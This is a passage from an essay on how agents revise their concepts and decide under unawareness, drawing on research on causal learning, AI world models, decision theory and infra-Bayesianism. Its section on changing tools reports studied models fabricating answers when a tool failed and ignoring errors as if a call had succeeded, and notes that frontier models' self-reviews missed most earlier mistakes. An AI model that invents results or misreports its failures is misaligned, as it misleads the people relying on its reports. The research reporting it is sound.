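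Her employer then tells her about ability. This doesn't help, because people with MBAs still earn more than others of equal ability, thanks to their social skills. To remove the false link, the employer has to name every common cause, and there may be many. Burkovskaya and Starkov also prove that no data can refute a model that only leaves variables out, without adding or reversing causal links.

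An agent that only observes, like the employee, may not be able to detect the error if it lacks a concept, because the missing variable may be the only thing that would expose it. Experiments can reveal that a causal model is wrong before anybody knows what is missing from it. If the employer paid for a randomly chosen group of staff to take the degree, their earnings would not rise, and the employee could see this without having heard of social skills.

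### How people revise their models

In Bayesian theories of causal learning, the agent keeps a credence in every possible model, which soon becomes impractical as variables are added. There are 25 ways to connect three variables with causal arrows without creating a loop, 543 for four variables and 29,281 for five. Neil Bramley and colleagues argued in "Formalizing Neurath's Ship" (2017) that people do something much simpler. Halpern and colleagues quote their proposal that people keep "only a single hypothesis about the global causal model" and change it locally. With five variables, a learner who reconsiders one pair at a time has ten pairs to go through and three options for each: an arrow in either direction, or none.

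Bramley and colleagues found support for this in three experiments in which people intervened on small causal systems to work out how the parts were connected. Their paper's title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite a compatible result from a more recent experiment by Aina and Schneider, in which many people relied only on the model that fitted best.

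A failed prediction alone doesn't show whether a model needs a small repair or a replacement. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the early nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that there was another planet. Urbain Le Verrier's calculations led them to Neptune in 1846. He later explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit in much the same way, by supposing there was a planet close to the Sun, but nobody ever found one.

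A learner who makes only small changes to a model can also get stuck. To get from Darwin's pangenesis to the modern view of heredity, a biologist has to add hereditary material, connect it to the bodies of both parent and child, and remove the direct causal link from the parent's body to the child's. The first change explains nothing without the others, so someone who accepts only changes that immediately improve the model's fit to the data may never make it.

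Even people who replace a concept seem to keep the old one. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked adults with years of science education to judge statements as true or false as quickly as possible. Some statements, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth", are true both in science and in the naive theories that children start with, while others, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun", are true only in science. In all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics, people were slower and less accurate on statements where science and the naive theory disagree. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning a scientific theory suppresses the earlier one without erasing it.

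Some of the delay could come from particular statements being difficult or unfamiliar, although the study used similar relations in both kinds of statement to reduce this effect. If the study's interpretation is right, an agent that resembles people can't assume it has stopped using a concept just because it no longer believes in it.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton

An AI system can predict very well and still lack the concept that explains its predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. It would have passed any reasonable test of its orbit predictions.

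They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network on some true forces and had it predict others. Its predictions were poor, so they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the predictions followed. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, it produced the correct law every time.

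A test with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often got the position of the pieces wrong when tested on it, but the wrong board usually allowed the same next moves as the right one. The networks had learned few distinctions beyond those their training required.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the planetary network received its data. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. They used continuous coordinates on a simpler version of the problem, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured how accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

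| Positions available | Newton's forces | Shape of Kepler's ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 past positions of a planet fitted an ellipse to them, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When a network was given only two, it computed something very close to forces. The network that fitted an ellipse predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their predictions would therefore have kept Kepler's concepts and dropped Newton's.

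Liu and colleagues chose two positions because, under Newton's laws, the current position and the one before it are enough to predict the next. An agent could reasonably guess that the future depends only on the recent past, but an agent that had never heard of forces would have had less reason to prefer the version that predicted worse.

### Agents whose tools and rules change

Researchers have also changed the rules of tasks that AI agents already know how to do. In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in a survival game whose rules can differ from the ones a language model would expect. They tested it both as a standard agent and with their own system, OntoAct. In this system, the language model proposes hypotheses, and a separate program marks each one as confirmed, refuted or still open by comparing it with the agent's observations. The scores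 combine success rates on the game's goals, with a maximum of 100.

| Game world | Standard agent | OntoAct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rules | 31.9 | 29.7 |
| Changed terrain | 12.7 | 34.3 |
| Changed requirements for tasks | 3.3 | 20.7 |
| Changed terrain, survival rules and requirements | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Average of seven altered worlds | 8.0 | 15.9 |

The standard agent did about a quarter as well in the altered worlds as in the usual one. Explicitly testing hypotheses doubled its average score, but no method tested scored above 1.8 when all three kinds of change were combined. Each figure for a single world comes from only five games, so small differences mean little. Letting the model reason before it acted raised the averages to 13.1 and 23.0.

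OntoAct can drop a refuted hypothesis, but any new one must use the fixed set of types and relations that Lee and colleagues gave it. It can therefore revise its hypotheses but can't replace this ontology.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use software tools, then changed the tools to see which habits survived. One copy had learned by imitating correct examples and the other by trial and error with rewards. In one test, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1, and its description gave the new figure. The copy trained by imitation often went back to 0.5, while the copy trained with rewards usually followed the new description. When told that a tool was obsolete and what had replaced it, the copy trained by imitation tended to carry on as if its call had succeeded.

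Both copies did badly when the steps were reversed, so that the agent needed tool B's result before it could use tool A. They often kept using the old order even though the instructions gave the new one.

When an essential tool failed and there was no substitute, the model trained by imitation ignored the error. The copy trained with rewards acknowledged the error but made up an answer anyway. Every problem it trained on had a solution, so it had never needed to stop.

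Much of this came from the training data. Before imitation training, Qwen2.5-7B refused such impossible tasks 12% of the time, and afterwards it almost never did. When Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the training examples by introducing errors, renamed tools and impossible tasks, refusals rose to over 99%. Accuracy with the steps reversed also improved, from 28 points below the usual level to 10 below. Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its error rates don't carry over to them. But an agent of any size has had no practice at noticing that its model has failed if it has only seen that model succeed.

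Larger models also fall back on old concepts. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to work out the laws, state them precisely, make predictions and then review its own work. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force equals mass times velocity rather than mass times acceleration, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world.

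In the hardest world, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong by using ordinary physics. In the world with the changed force law, for example, an object pushed from rest with a steady force for twice as long travels twice as far, whereas in ours it travels four times as far. A model that reverts to Newton's laws will still correctly predict that the object goes further. Shtulman and Valcarcel found something similar in people, although Zhang's models had been asked to suspend a true theory rather than a naive one.

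The models were also bad at noticing their mistakes. In at least two thirds of the trials that contained an earlier error, the model's review reported none. This is probably the most worrying of Zhang's results for an agent that has to detect its own failures, and it suggests that checks should not rely on the agent's own opinion of its work.

### Models trained only on old texts

In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether an AI system can replace a theory. The system would be trained only on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Current models were trained on text about relativity, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its knowledge from after that date.

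*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival proposals, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which one was a reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names and 48% of the time when they were disguised. Guessing would score 50%. The model still got the disguised Einstein and Lorentz pair right every time, so it may have recognised that case from the details. The test had only five cases, two of them invented, but it suggests that the model was mostly relying on memorised history.

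Several groups have trained models from scratch on old texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with about 7 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained one with 13 billion on English text from before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question but don't report trying to answer it. Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult, since their model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. After seeing a few examples, it can write very short programs in a modern programming language, so it can learn some things that didn't exist when its texts were written.

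*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the closest thing to a physics trial. Its developer trained a model on text from before 1900, then rewarded it for reasoning about results that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This tests whether a model can explain why a theory fails once someone has pointed out the evidence against it. Hassabis's test would be harder, because the model would have to pick out Mercury's orbit from the many unexplained observations in its training texts and work out that it needed a new theory of gravity, not another planet.

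## Choosing while expecting one's concepts to change

A physicist in 1911 who suspected that Newton's theory of gravity would be replaced still had to decide how far to rely on it, because nobody had the concepts of general relativity yet. An agent in that position can check whether its present beliefs fit what it expects to believe later, and leave room in its decisions for outcomes it can't describe.

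### Matching present credence to expected credence

The conservationist who was waiting for a drought forecast could check that her possible future credences averaged to the one she held already. Steele and Stefánsson propose a similar check for an agent that expects new concepts. They call it Awareness Reflection. Suppose the agent predicts that the only thing that will happen to it between now and some later time is that its awareness will grow. Its present credence in any proposition $A$ should then equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is:

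$$P(A) = \sum_i P(P^+_i)\, P^+_i(A).$$

Here $P^+_i$ is one of the sets of credences the agent might end up with, and $P(P^+_i)$ is its present credence that it will end up with that set.

In their example, someone is deciding whether to spend the day at the beach. She has thought of sunny and cloudy weather but not mist, though she suspects there is a kind of weather she has missed. She expects to work out what it is, and thinks this will leave her with one of two sets of credences, which she considers equally likely.

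| | Sunny | Cloudy | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Later, first possibility | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later, second possibility | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

She satisfies Awareness Reflection, since the first and last rows match. But she is certain to break reverse Bayesianism, which would keep the ratio of sun to cloud fixed. She now thinks sun and cloud equally likely, and she knows that she will soon think one of them three times as likely as the other. Someone who plans to keep every old credence unchanged will satisfy Awareness Reflection automatically, so the new principle is strictly weaker. It allows an agent to expect a large change of mind, provided the agent doesn't expect the change to go in a particular direction.

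The difference can affect what she does. If she dislikes being uncertain about her own future opinions, she may stay home to avoid arriving at the beach just as she becomes convinced that it will be cloudy. Someone who expected to keep the old ratio would not have this worry.

### The betting argument

Steele and Stefánsson adapt an argument that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used for ordinary learning. The argument starts from a version of the principle for a single future state: supposing that an agent will later give $A$ a credence of $r$, she should give it $r$ now.

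Suppose the beach-goer breaks this rule. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence in sun will fall to 0.2, but even on the supposition that it does, she now gives sun 0.5. A bookmaker can sell her three bets at prices she considers fair:

1. For 25p, a bet that pays £1 if her credence falls to 0.2 and the day is sunny.
2. For 25p, a bet that pays 50p if her credence doesn't fall to 0.2.
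3. For 15p, a bet that pays 30p if it does.

She has paid 65p. If her credence doesn't fall, she collects 50p and has lost 15p. If it falls, she collects 30p from the third bet, and the bookmaker then offers her 20p for a promise to pay him £1 if it is sunny. She thinks this price is fair because her credence is now 0.2. The promise cancels her first bet whatever the weather, so she has received 50p in total and has again lost 15p.

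The argument assumes that she chooses bets by their expected value and has a credence in each of her possible future states. The second assumption is demanding. If she has no such credences, the argument supports only the weaker rule that she shouldn't have a conditional credence that differs from the future one. She must also be certain that only her awareness will change. She doesn't have to know what she will discover, because the bets are only about whether it will be sunny and her own opinion about that.

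### Whether to defer to a self with other concepts

That last point works for the weather because the agent still has the concept "sunny" after discovering mist. Steele and Stefánsson's formula applies only if the later self still has a credence in each old proposition. A physicist who believed in the ether could reasonably ask what credence her successors would give to a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Asking what density they would assign to the ether would help her less, because there is no ether in relativity. An agent that expects its ontology to be replaced should therefore apply the principle to claims that its successor will probably still be able to state, especially observations.

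For a whole theory, the principle can still give a useful answer. If an agent is 95% sure that its more aware self would give the theory almost no credence, and thinks that self would otherwise be almost certain of it, the agent should give the theory about 5% credence today. An agent that accepts the historical record and still reports 90% confidence in its fundamental physics violates the principle.

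Whether to defer to one's later self depends on how that self came by its opinions. Steele and Stefánsson exclude deference to changes caused by mind-altering drugs, or by experiences so disruptive that they replace a person's beliefs with others that are no better. Subtler influences matter too, such as people's tendency to judge a danger more likely once somebody describes it in detail. Someone who expects a vivid briefing to frighten her into judging a danger more likely shouldn't raise her estimate in advance.

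But an agent can't always separate the insight from the fright, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that no general test shows which changes in credence are sound. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), they accept that a version of the principle for values "may rarely be applicable". The principle is best used to identify an agent that plans with one figure but expects to use a different one when better informed.

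### A column for the unknown

Solar radiation management would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it at anything close to the scale needed, although large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. Steele and Stefánsson set out the decision in a table whose last column represents outcomes planners haven't thought of. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented.

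| | Cools as planned | Cools but causes severe smog | Something else | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Use it | 10 | 2 | −40 | −1.6 |
| Don't use it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner should reject the technique, even though using it is better in both of the events she can describe. Being better in every listed event settles the choice only if the list covers everything that could happen. The rest is an ordinary expected-value calculation: 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 40 = −1.6. She doesn't need a special rule for caution because the last column already accounts for the risk.

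Caution can also count against doing nothing. The table gives 0 for the unknown consequences of leaving the climate alone, but warming may also have effects that no one expects. If these are worth −10, doing nothing has an expected value of −2, and the planner should use the technique after all. People often fill in the last column only for the new option, which makes the familiar one look safer than it is.

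An observer can infer the planner's attitude to the unknown outcome from her choice. If she has the credences in the table, prefers the technique in both listed events and still turns it down, she must think the unknown outcome at least 32 points worse with the technique than without it. This method fails if she suspects that every event on her list will later split by some property she can't name, because she then has no fully described outcome to compare with the vague ones. It can still work for a single event if she can describe "smog, and otherwise no change". The observer can then infer her attitude to "smog, and something else" from how she compares the options with and without the words "and otherwise no change".

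The planner herself learns nothing from this, though. She wants to know what to write in the column before she chooses.

### Where the value of the unknown comes from

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) treat choosing while expecting one's concepts to change as a matter of attitude toward the unknown. Their theory, published in its final form in 2017, includes a "utility of the unknown", which is high for people whom the unknown excites and low for people who fear it. Their earlier model built states from actions and consequences, and the new one adds "none of the above" to the consequences. With two actions and two known consequences, each action can then have three results, which gives nine states. The agent can fully describe only the four that don't include "none of the above".

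Karni and Vierø require that anyone offering a bet be able to describe the prize and deliver it. This rules out promising a consequence that has no description yet, so to measure the utility of the unknown they add actions that deliver whatever consequence occurs in a state the agent can't fully describe. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (2011) addresses a similar problem using ignorance aversion, a dislike of uncertainty that comes from factors one is unaware of.

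The theory also assigns a probability to discovering something new, and that probability can rise or fall after a discovery. When explorers found new parts of the Earth, fewer were left to find. Relativity and the structure of DNA settled some old questions but made scientists think they were more ignorant than they had supposed.

A planner's temperament seems a poor reason for or against changing the climate. Steele and Stefánsson call relying on temperament to value the unknown "a far last resort". They think the agent should instead ask how someone with its present preferences and beliefs, but more awareness, would judge the outcome. If the agent isn't sure, it should average over the possible answers.

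The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose whether to become a parent on the basis of what it will be like, because only parents know. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a prospective parent can still consider the ways she might come to value the experience and how likely each is, partly by observing similar people who have had children. This is convincing for parenthood, which billions of people have experienced, but people deciding whether to dim Earth's sunlight can't observe others who have done the same on their own planets.

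Averaging values and probabilities separately can give the wrong expected value when an agent expects both to change. Suppose the planner thinks there are two equally likely ways she will come to see the unknown outcome. In the first, its value is −60 and its probability is 0.3. In the second, its value is −20 and its probability is 0.1. The averages are −40 and 0.2, as in the table, and their product is −8. But the outcome would contribute −18 in the first case and −2 in the second, which average to −10. Steele and Stefánsson's more general rule uses the −10, so the expected value of the technique falls from −1.6 to −3.6. Separate averaging makes the planner too optimistic whenever the worse discoveries are also the ones that would seem more likely.

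The record of past surprises is another source of figures. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, prove that a player in their model of games can't deduce that there are propositions he is unaware of. But he can remember being surprised and see that other players have missed things, and both give him inductive reasons to think he is missing something now. Rather than turn these reasons into a utility, Grant and Quiggin suggest that he rule out actions that induction gives him reason to think will have unforeseen consequences. They connect this with the precautionary principle, which people often invoke in regulating environmental risks.

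As a ban, this is very blunt, because nearly everything worth doing has unforeseen consequences. Steele and Stefánsson compare the thinking behind it to Murphy's law and would use narrower classes of decision. Someone changing career might find that the surprises in such decisions are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. If 10 of 50 past releases of foreign insects had serious effects that nobody had listed, a conservationist has a reasonable starting point for the probability and value in her last column. The planner of solar radiation management has to decide whether her project belongs with volcanic eruptions, new industrial technologies or pest control, and that classification may determine her decision.

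Halpern and colleagues ask a different question: how much it would be worth to discover that one's model is wrong. If $\xi(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ turns up something the agent can't explain, and $v^*$ is the single value she gives any such discovery, the value of the action is

$$\xi(a)\,v^* + \big(1-\xi(a)\big) \times \text{the value her present models predict}.$$

This could lead their imaginary tribe to give up its dawn ritual. Each morning with the ritual and a sunrise is worth 9. If the tribe values each day at 90% of the day before, performing the ritual forever is worth 90. If the tribe is right that the sun won't rise without the ritual, skipping it once loses 9 and leaves 81. Suppose the sun would rise anyway and a morning without the ritual is worth 10, so discovering this is actually worth 100. A tribe that somehow guessed this value would skip the ritual only if it thought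 the chance of the sun rising anyway was above 47%. If it hoped for a discovery worth 200, a chance of 8% would be enough.

The formula lets the probability of a surprise depend on the action, which is a clear advantage over a single general attitude to novelty. But giving every discovery the same value is a serious limitation for decisions like the planner's, because she would much rather discover an unknown side effect in a small trial than after treating the whole atmosphere. If she lets $v^*$ depend on the action as well, the formula gives her a reason to start with the trial rather than the whole planet.

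### Thinking longer before choosing

An agent can also try to fill in the missing distinctions before it acts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call this value refinement and prove that it has positive expected value under certain conditions. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide it so that each gets everything they care about.

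For one agent, the proof is short. Let $A$ be the best option as the agent now describes it, with value $U_0(A)$. Thinking will split it into two more specific options worth $u_1$ and $u_2$, and $q$ is the probability that doing $A$ would have meant doing the first. The agent doesn't know any of these numbers yet. London and Mohseni assume that its present valuation equals the one it expects to have after thinking:

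$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[q u_1 + (1-q)u_2\big].$$

They also assume that both versions have some chance of being what the agent would have done, and that $u_1$ and $u_2$ might differ. The larger of two different numbers always exceeds a weighted average of them, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u_1,u_2)\big] > U_0(A).$$

Suppose the conservationist's best option is to uproot the cactus by hand, which she values at 10. She suspects there are two ways of doing this that she hasn't distinguished. There is a 50% chance that one is worth 14 and the other 6, with each equally likely to be the one she would use if she acted now, and a 50% chance that both are worth 10. If she acts now, she can expect 10. If she thinks first, she can expect 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. This is consistent with Awareness Reflection because the gain comes from being able to choose the better way if the two differ, not from an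 expected rise in her opinion of uprooting in general.

The gain depends on being able to choose between the two versions. If she splits "release the moth" into a version in which the moth becomes a pest and one in which it doesn't, she describes the risk better but still can't choose the version she prefers. London and Mohseni's theorem covers distinctions among things an agent can do. When the distinction is between ways the world might be, she needs research that shows which version she would get, and I. J. Good had already proved that such evidence, if free, doesn't lower expected value under standard conditions.

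Thinking also takes effort. London and Mohseni show that if each round takes a fixed amount of effort and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the effort. If the rounds are worth 2, 1 and 0.4 and each takes 0.7 of effort, in the same units, the conservationist should stop after two, with a net gain of 1.6.

A deadline can change the answer more abruptly. If there is a 20% chance that the cactus will spread out of control while she thinks, making every option worthless, the expected value of waiting falls from 12 to 9.6 and she should start digging. With these figures, she should wait only if the risk is below one in six.

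To use the stopping rule, the agent must estimate how much it will gain from distinctions it hasn't drawn. That is as hard as filling in the column for the unknown, and past experience is again the best guide. Someone who has often found a better plan after a day's thought has a reason to spend a day thinking before acting. The theorem provides a useful default, that an agent with time to spare and a vague description of its options should look more closely, but it doesn't specify when to stop.

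### Committing before the concepts arrive

If more awareness usually helps, an agent should be slow to restrict its future choices. Steele and Stefánsson extend Awareness Reflection to preferences. An agent shouldn't prefer one option now while predicting that it will prefer another if only its awareness changes. Suppose someone wants to go to the beach but predicts that she would rather stay at home once she has thought of a kind of weather she is now unaware of. She would pay to stop herself from staying at home, and so would be paying to act on less knowledge. They contrast her with a man who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, since he may know more about small children now than he will later.

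An agent that expects new concepts can't write a complete plan, because some branches would have to specify actions for situations it can't describe (Vierø 2021, *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*). The agent in Vierø's model plans using a forecast of its own future preferences and revises the plan when it discovers something. Looking back, it still thinks the original plan was right given what it knew then.

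This flexibility can put an agent at a disadvantage against other agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to give way. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that advanced AI systems might race to make such commitments while they are still unaware of important possibilities. They study "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that looked best before the game began, even if what they see during the game makes it look bad.

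In their example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who can predict her policy. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and −10 if they crash. She knows only of normal opponents, who will swerve if they foresee that she will dare, so she commits to daring every time. Then an opponent dares, and it occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy and dare no matter what she does.

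If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new thought and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability $p$ she should have given to a crazy opponent at the start, and which policy would have been best given that probability. Always daring was worth $-10p$ on average. Swerving when the opponent dares was worth −1, because normal opponents would have foreseen it and dared. She should therefore swerve if $p$ is 0.2, since −1 is better than −2, but keep her commitment to dare if $p$ is 0.05, since −0.5 is better than −1.

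Open-mindedness can leave an agent open to exploitation. If a normal opponent foresees that the idea of a crazy driver will make Alice swerve, he can dare in order to put that idea into her head. She then gets −1 against someone who would have given way to a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no policy can both be the best according to the agent's new understanding and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property. They also describe a compromise in which the agent revises its policy except where that would leave it open to exploitation, but in this game Alice would then go back to always daring.

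Their preference seems right as long as Alice is somewhat suspicious when she sets $p$. If an opponent can choose which possibilities she thinks of, he can pick ones that suit him, so she should ask why she is having this thought now. Macé and colleagues leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so because others may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make its threats more credible. But an AI system that reasoned this way early on could lock in a policy based on a very incomplete list of what its rivals might be like.

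### When the unknown leaves no ranking

All these methods need at least a rough figure for the unknown. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on the long-term risks of AI, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that impartial altruists often can't justify one. Impartial altruists give equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live, so consequences across the whole future matter to them. Most of those consequences may depend on possibilities they have never thought of or can describe only vaguely. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness.

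Suppose she is choosing between two charities. In the outcomes she can describe, which have a total credence of 0.8, the first does better by 1 unit. In the rest, she can only say that the difference lies somewhere between 100 units in favour of the first and 100 in favour of the second. The overall difference then lies between

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 100 = -19.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 100 = 20.8.$$

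She has no grounds for ranking either charity above the other. But they aren't equally good. If they were, a small improvement to the first would make it better than the second, yet doubling its advantage to 2 units still leaves a range from −18.4 to 21.6.

If she knew nothing at all about the unknown effects, she could fairly treat them as equally likely to favour either charity. They would then cancel out, and the first charity would win by 0.8. But she usually has a little evidence on both sides, such as how each charity might affect politics or technology, and no way to weigh it, so exact cancellation is a strong assumption. If the unknown effects favour the second charity by as little as 5 units on average, the second wins by 0.2.

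Steele and Stefánsson's approach suggests a better reply, which is to estimate the unknown from how similar choices have turned out. This would narrow the range if the altruist cared only about the next few decades, but nobody has observed how any charity affected the next million years. Awareness Reflection doesn't help much either, since she would need to assign probabilities to what she would think if she understood the far future.

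She has to choose something, and whatever she chooses will reveal a value for the unknown, but this gives her no reason to choose one charity over the other. Worst-case rules avoid the need for a probability, but they base the choice on the most frightening possibility.

DiGiovanni has worked with Kollin, Clifton and Macé on another response, called bracketing. Roughly, the altruist sets aside the people for whom she can't say which option is better and chooses by the effects on everyone else. She could then prefer a charity that clearly helps people alive today. The result may depend on how she divides up the consequences, and the people she sets aside may be most of those she wanted to help.

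DiGiovanni's argument is strong against anyone who claims to have calculated which charity is best for the whole future, but much weaker against agents with narrower goals. A donor who wants only to prevent as many malaria deaths as possible this year can leave the far future out of her calculation, and the resulting range of values may then be narrow enough for her to choose a charity.

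## Decision rules that do not need a true hypothesis

The altruist choosing between charities got stuck because she couldn't quantify what her list of possibilities left out. She could try to list every possibility, or look for a decision rule that still guarantees something when the truth isn't on her list.

### Putting every computable hypothesis on the list

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The weight of a hypothesis $h$ halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for it. If that program is $\ell(h)$ bits long, then

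$$w(h) \approx 2^{-\ell(h)}.$$

A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write starts with a tiny but nonzero weight, so the convergence theorems apply and the agent's extra predictive loss is at most about 100 bits.

If the world is computable, this agent never lacks a concept. In 1850 it would have given some weight to programs that simulate electrons. Its ontology still matters, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Relativity, for example, might take longer to write in a language whose basic terms describe the ether. But a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so a bad language only delays learning.

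No algorithm can calculate this prior exactly, so no real agent can use it. A cut-down version loses the guarantee. Suppose an agent considers a million programs, each of which takes up to a second to make a prediction. Running them one after another could take more than 11 days, so the list doesn't include the agent itself or any other agent that works the same way.

### Agents that have to predict each other

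This becomes a serious problem when two such agents meet. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly show each other a coin. Alice wins if the faces match and Bob wins if they differ. Alice thinks Bob either always shows heads or always shows tails, so she copies whatever he showed last. Bob thinks the same about her, so he shows the opposite of whatever she showed last. If both start with heads, Alice shows heads, heads, tails, tails and so on, while Bob shows heads, tails, tails, heads. Neither had considered that the other might play this way. Each can add the other's strategy to the list of strategies they consider possible. But each may then need a cleverer strategy to cope with the longer list, and the other's list won't include it.

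The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad, natural set of strategies that includes a good learner for that same set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe it as still open, despite progress using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary machine that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will print 1 and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such questions at random.

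*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build ideal agents that include each other, along with every computable universe, in their lists of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. Universes with similar agents in them take fewer bits to describe, so the prior favours them, and the agent treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. It expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

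This shows that equally complex agents can, in principle, all include the true hypothesis in their lists. But no physical computer can contain a reflective oracle, so a real agent still needs a way to choose when its list lacks the true hypothesis.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The usual approach is to assume nothing about the environment and try to do nearly as well as the best policy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak note that in the simplest repeated choice problems, the possible shortfall grows with the square root of the number of policies. Going from 100 policies to a million therefore multiplies the possible shortfall by 100.

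Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, takes a different approach by letting each hypothesis leave some things open. A hypothesis is now a credal set, a set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members. The agent takes the action with the best worst-case expectation:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{P \in K} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a,o)],$$

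where $K$ is the credal set and $r(a,o)$ is the reward for action $a$ when the outcome is $o$.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. If the agent thinks the chance of red is somewhere between 40% and 60%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40 to it, and so is the same bet on black. A Bayesian's values for the two bets would have to add up to $100. The agent can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour, which makes its chance of winning 50% regardless of the mix of balls.

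Kosoy's example of traffic lights shows why partial hypotheses are useful. Residents of one district drive to either the beach or the cinema, and the road to each has a light where it crosses a third road. The planner can learn the total number of trips but not how residents will divide them between the two destinations, which depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Suppose that each day residents make 1,000 trips and 500 cars on the third road pass both lights, and that each light has a 60-second cycle. A driver who arrives at a random time waits, on average, for the square of the red period divided by twice the cycle length.

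If every red lasts 30 seconds, the average wait at each light is 7.5 seconds and the daily total is 15,000 seconds, however the residents divide their trips. A planner who was sure they would all go to the beach could give that road 20 seconds of red and the cinema road 50, which would cut the total to about 10,400 seconds. If they all went to the cinema instead, the total would be about 27,900. A planner following the worst-case rule would choose 30 seconds for both roads. The planner's hypothesis is true even though it doesn't explain why people prefer the beach.

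Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, say this makes the realizability assumption "much weaker and more realistic". At least one hypothesis on the list must still be true, in the sense that the world always behaves in a way that hypothesis allows.

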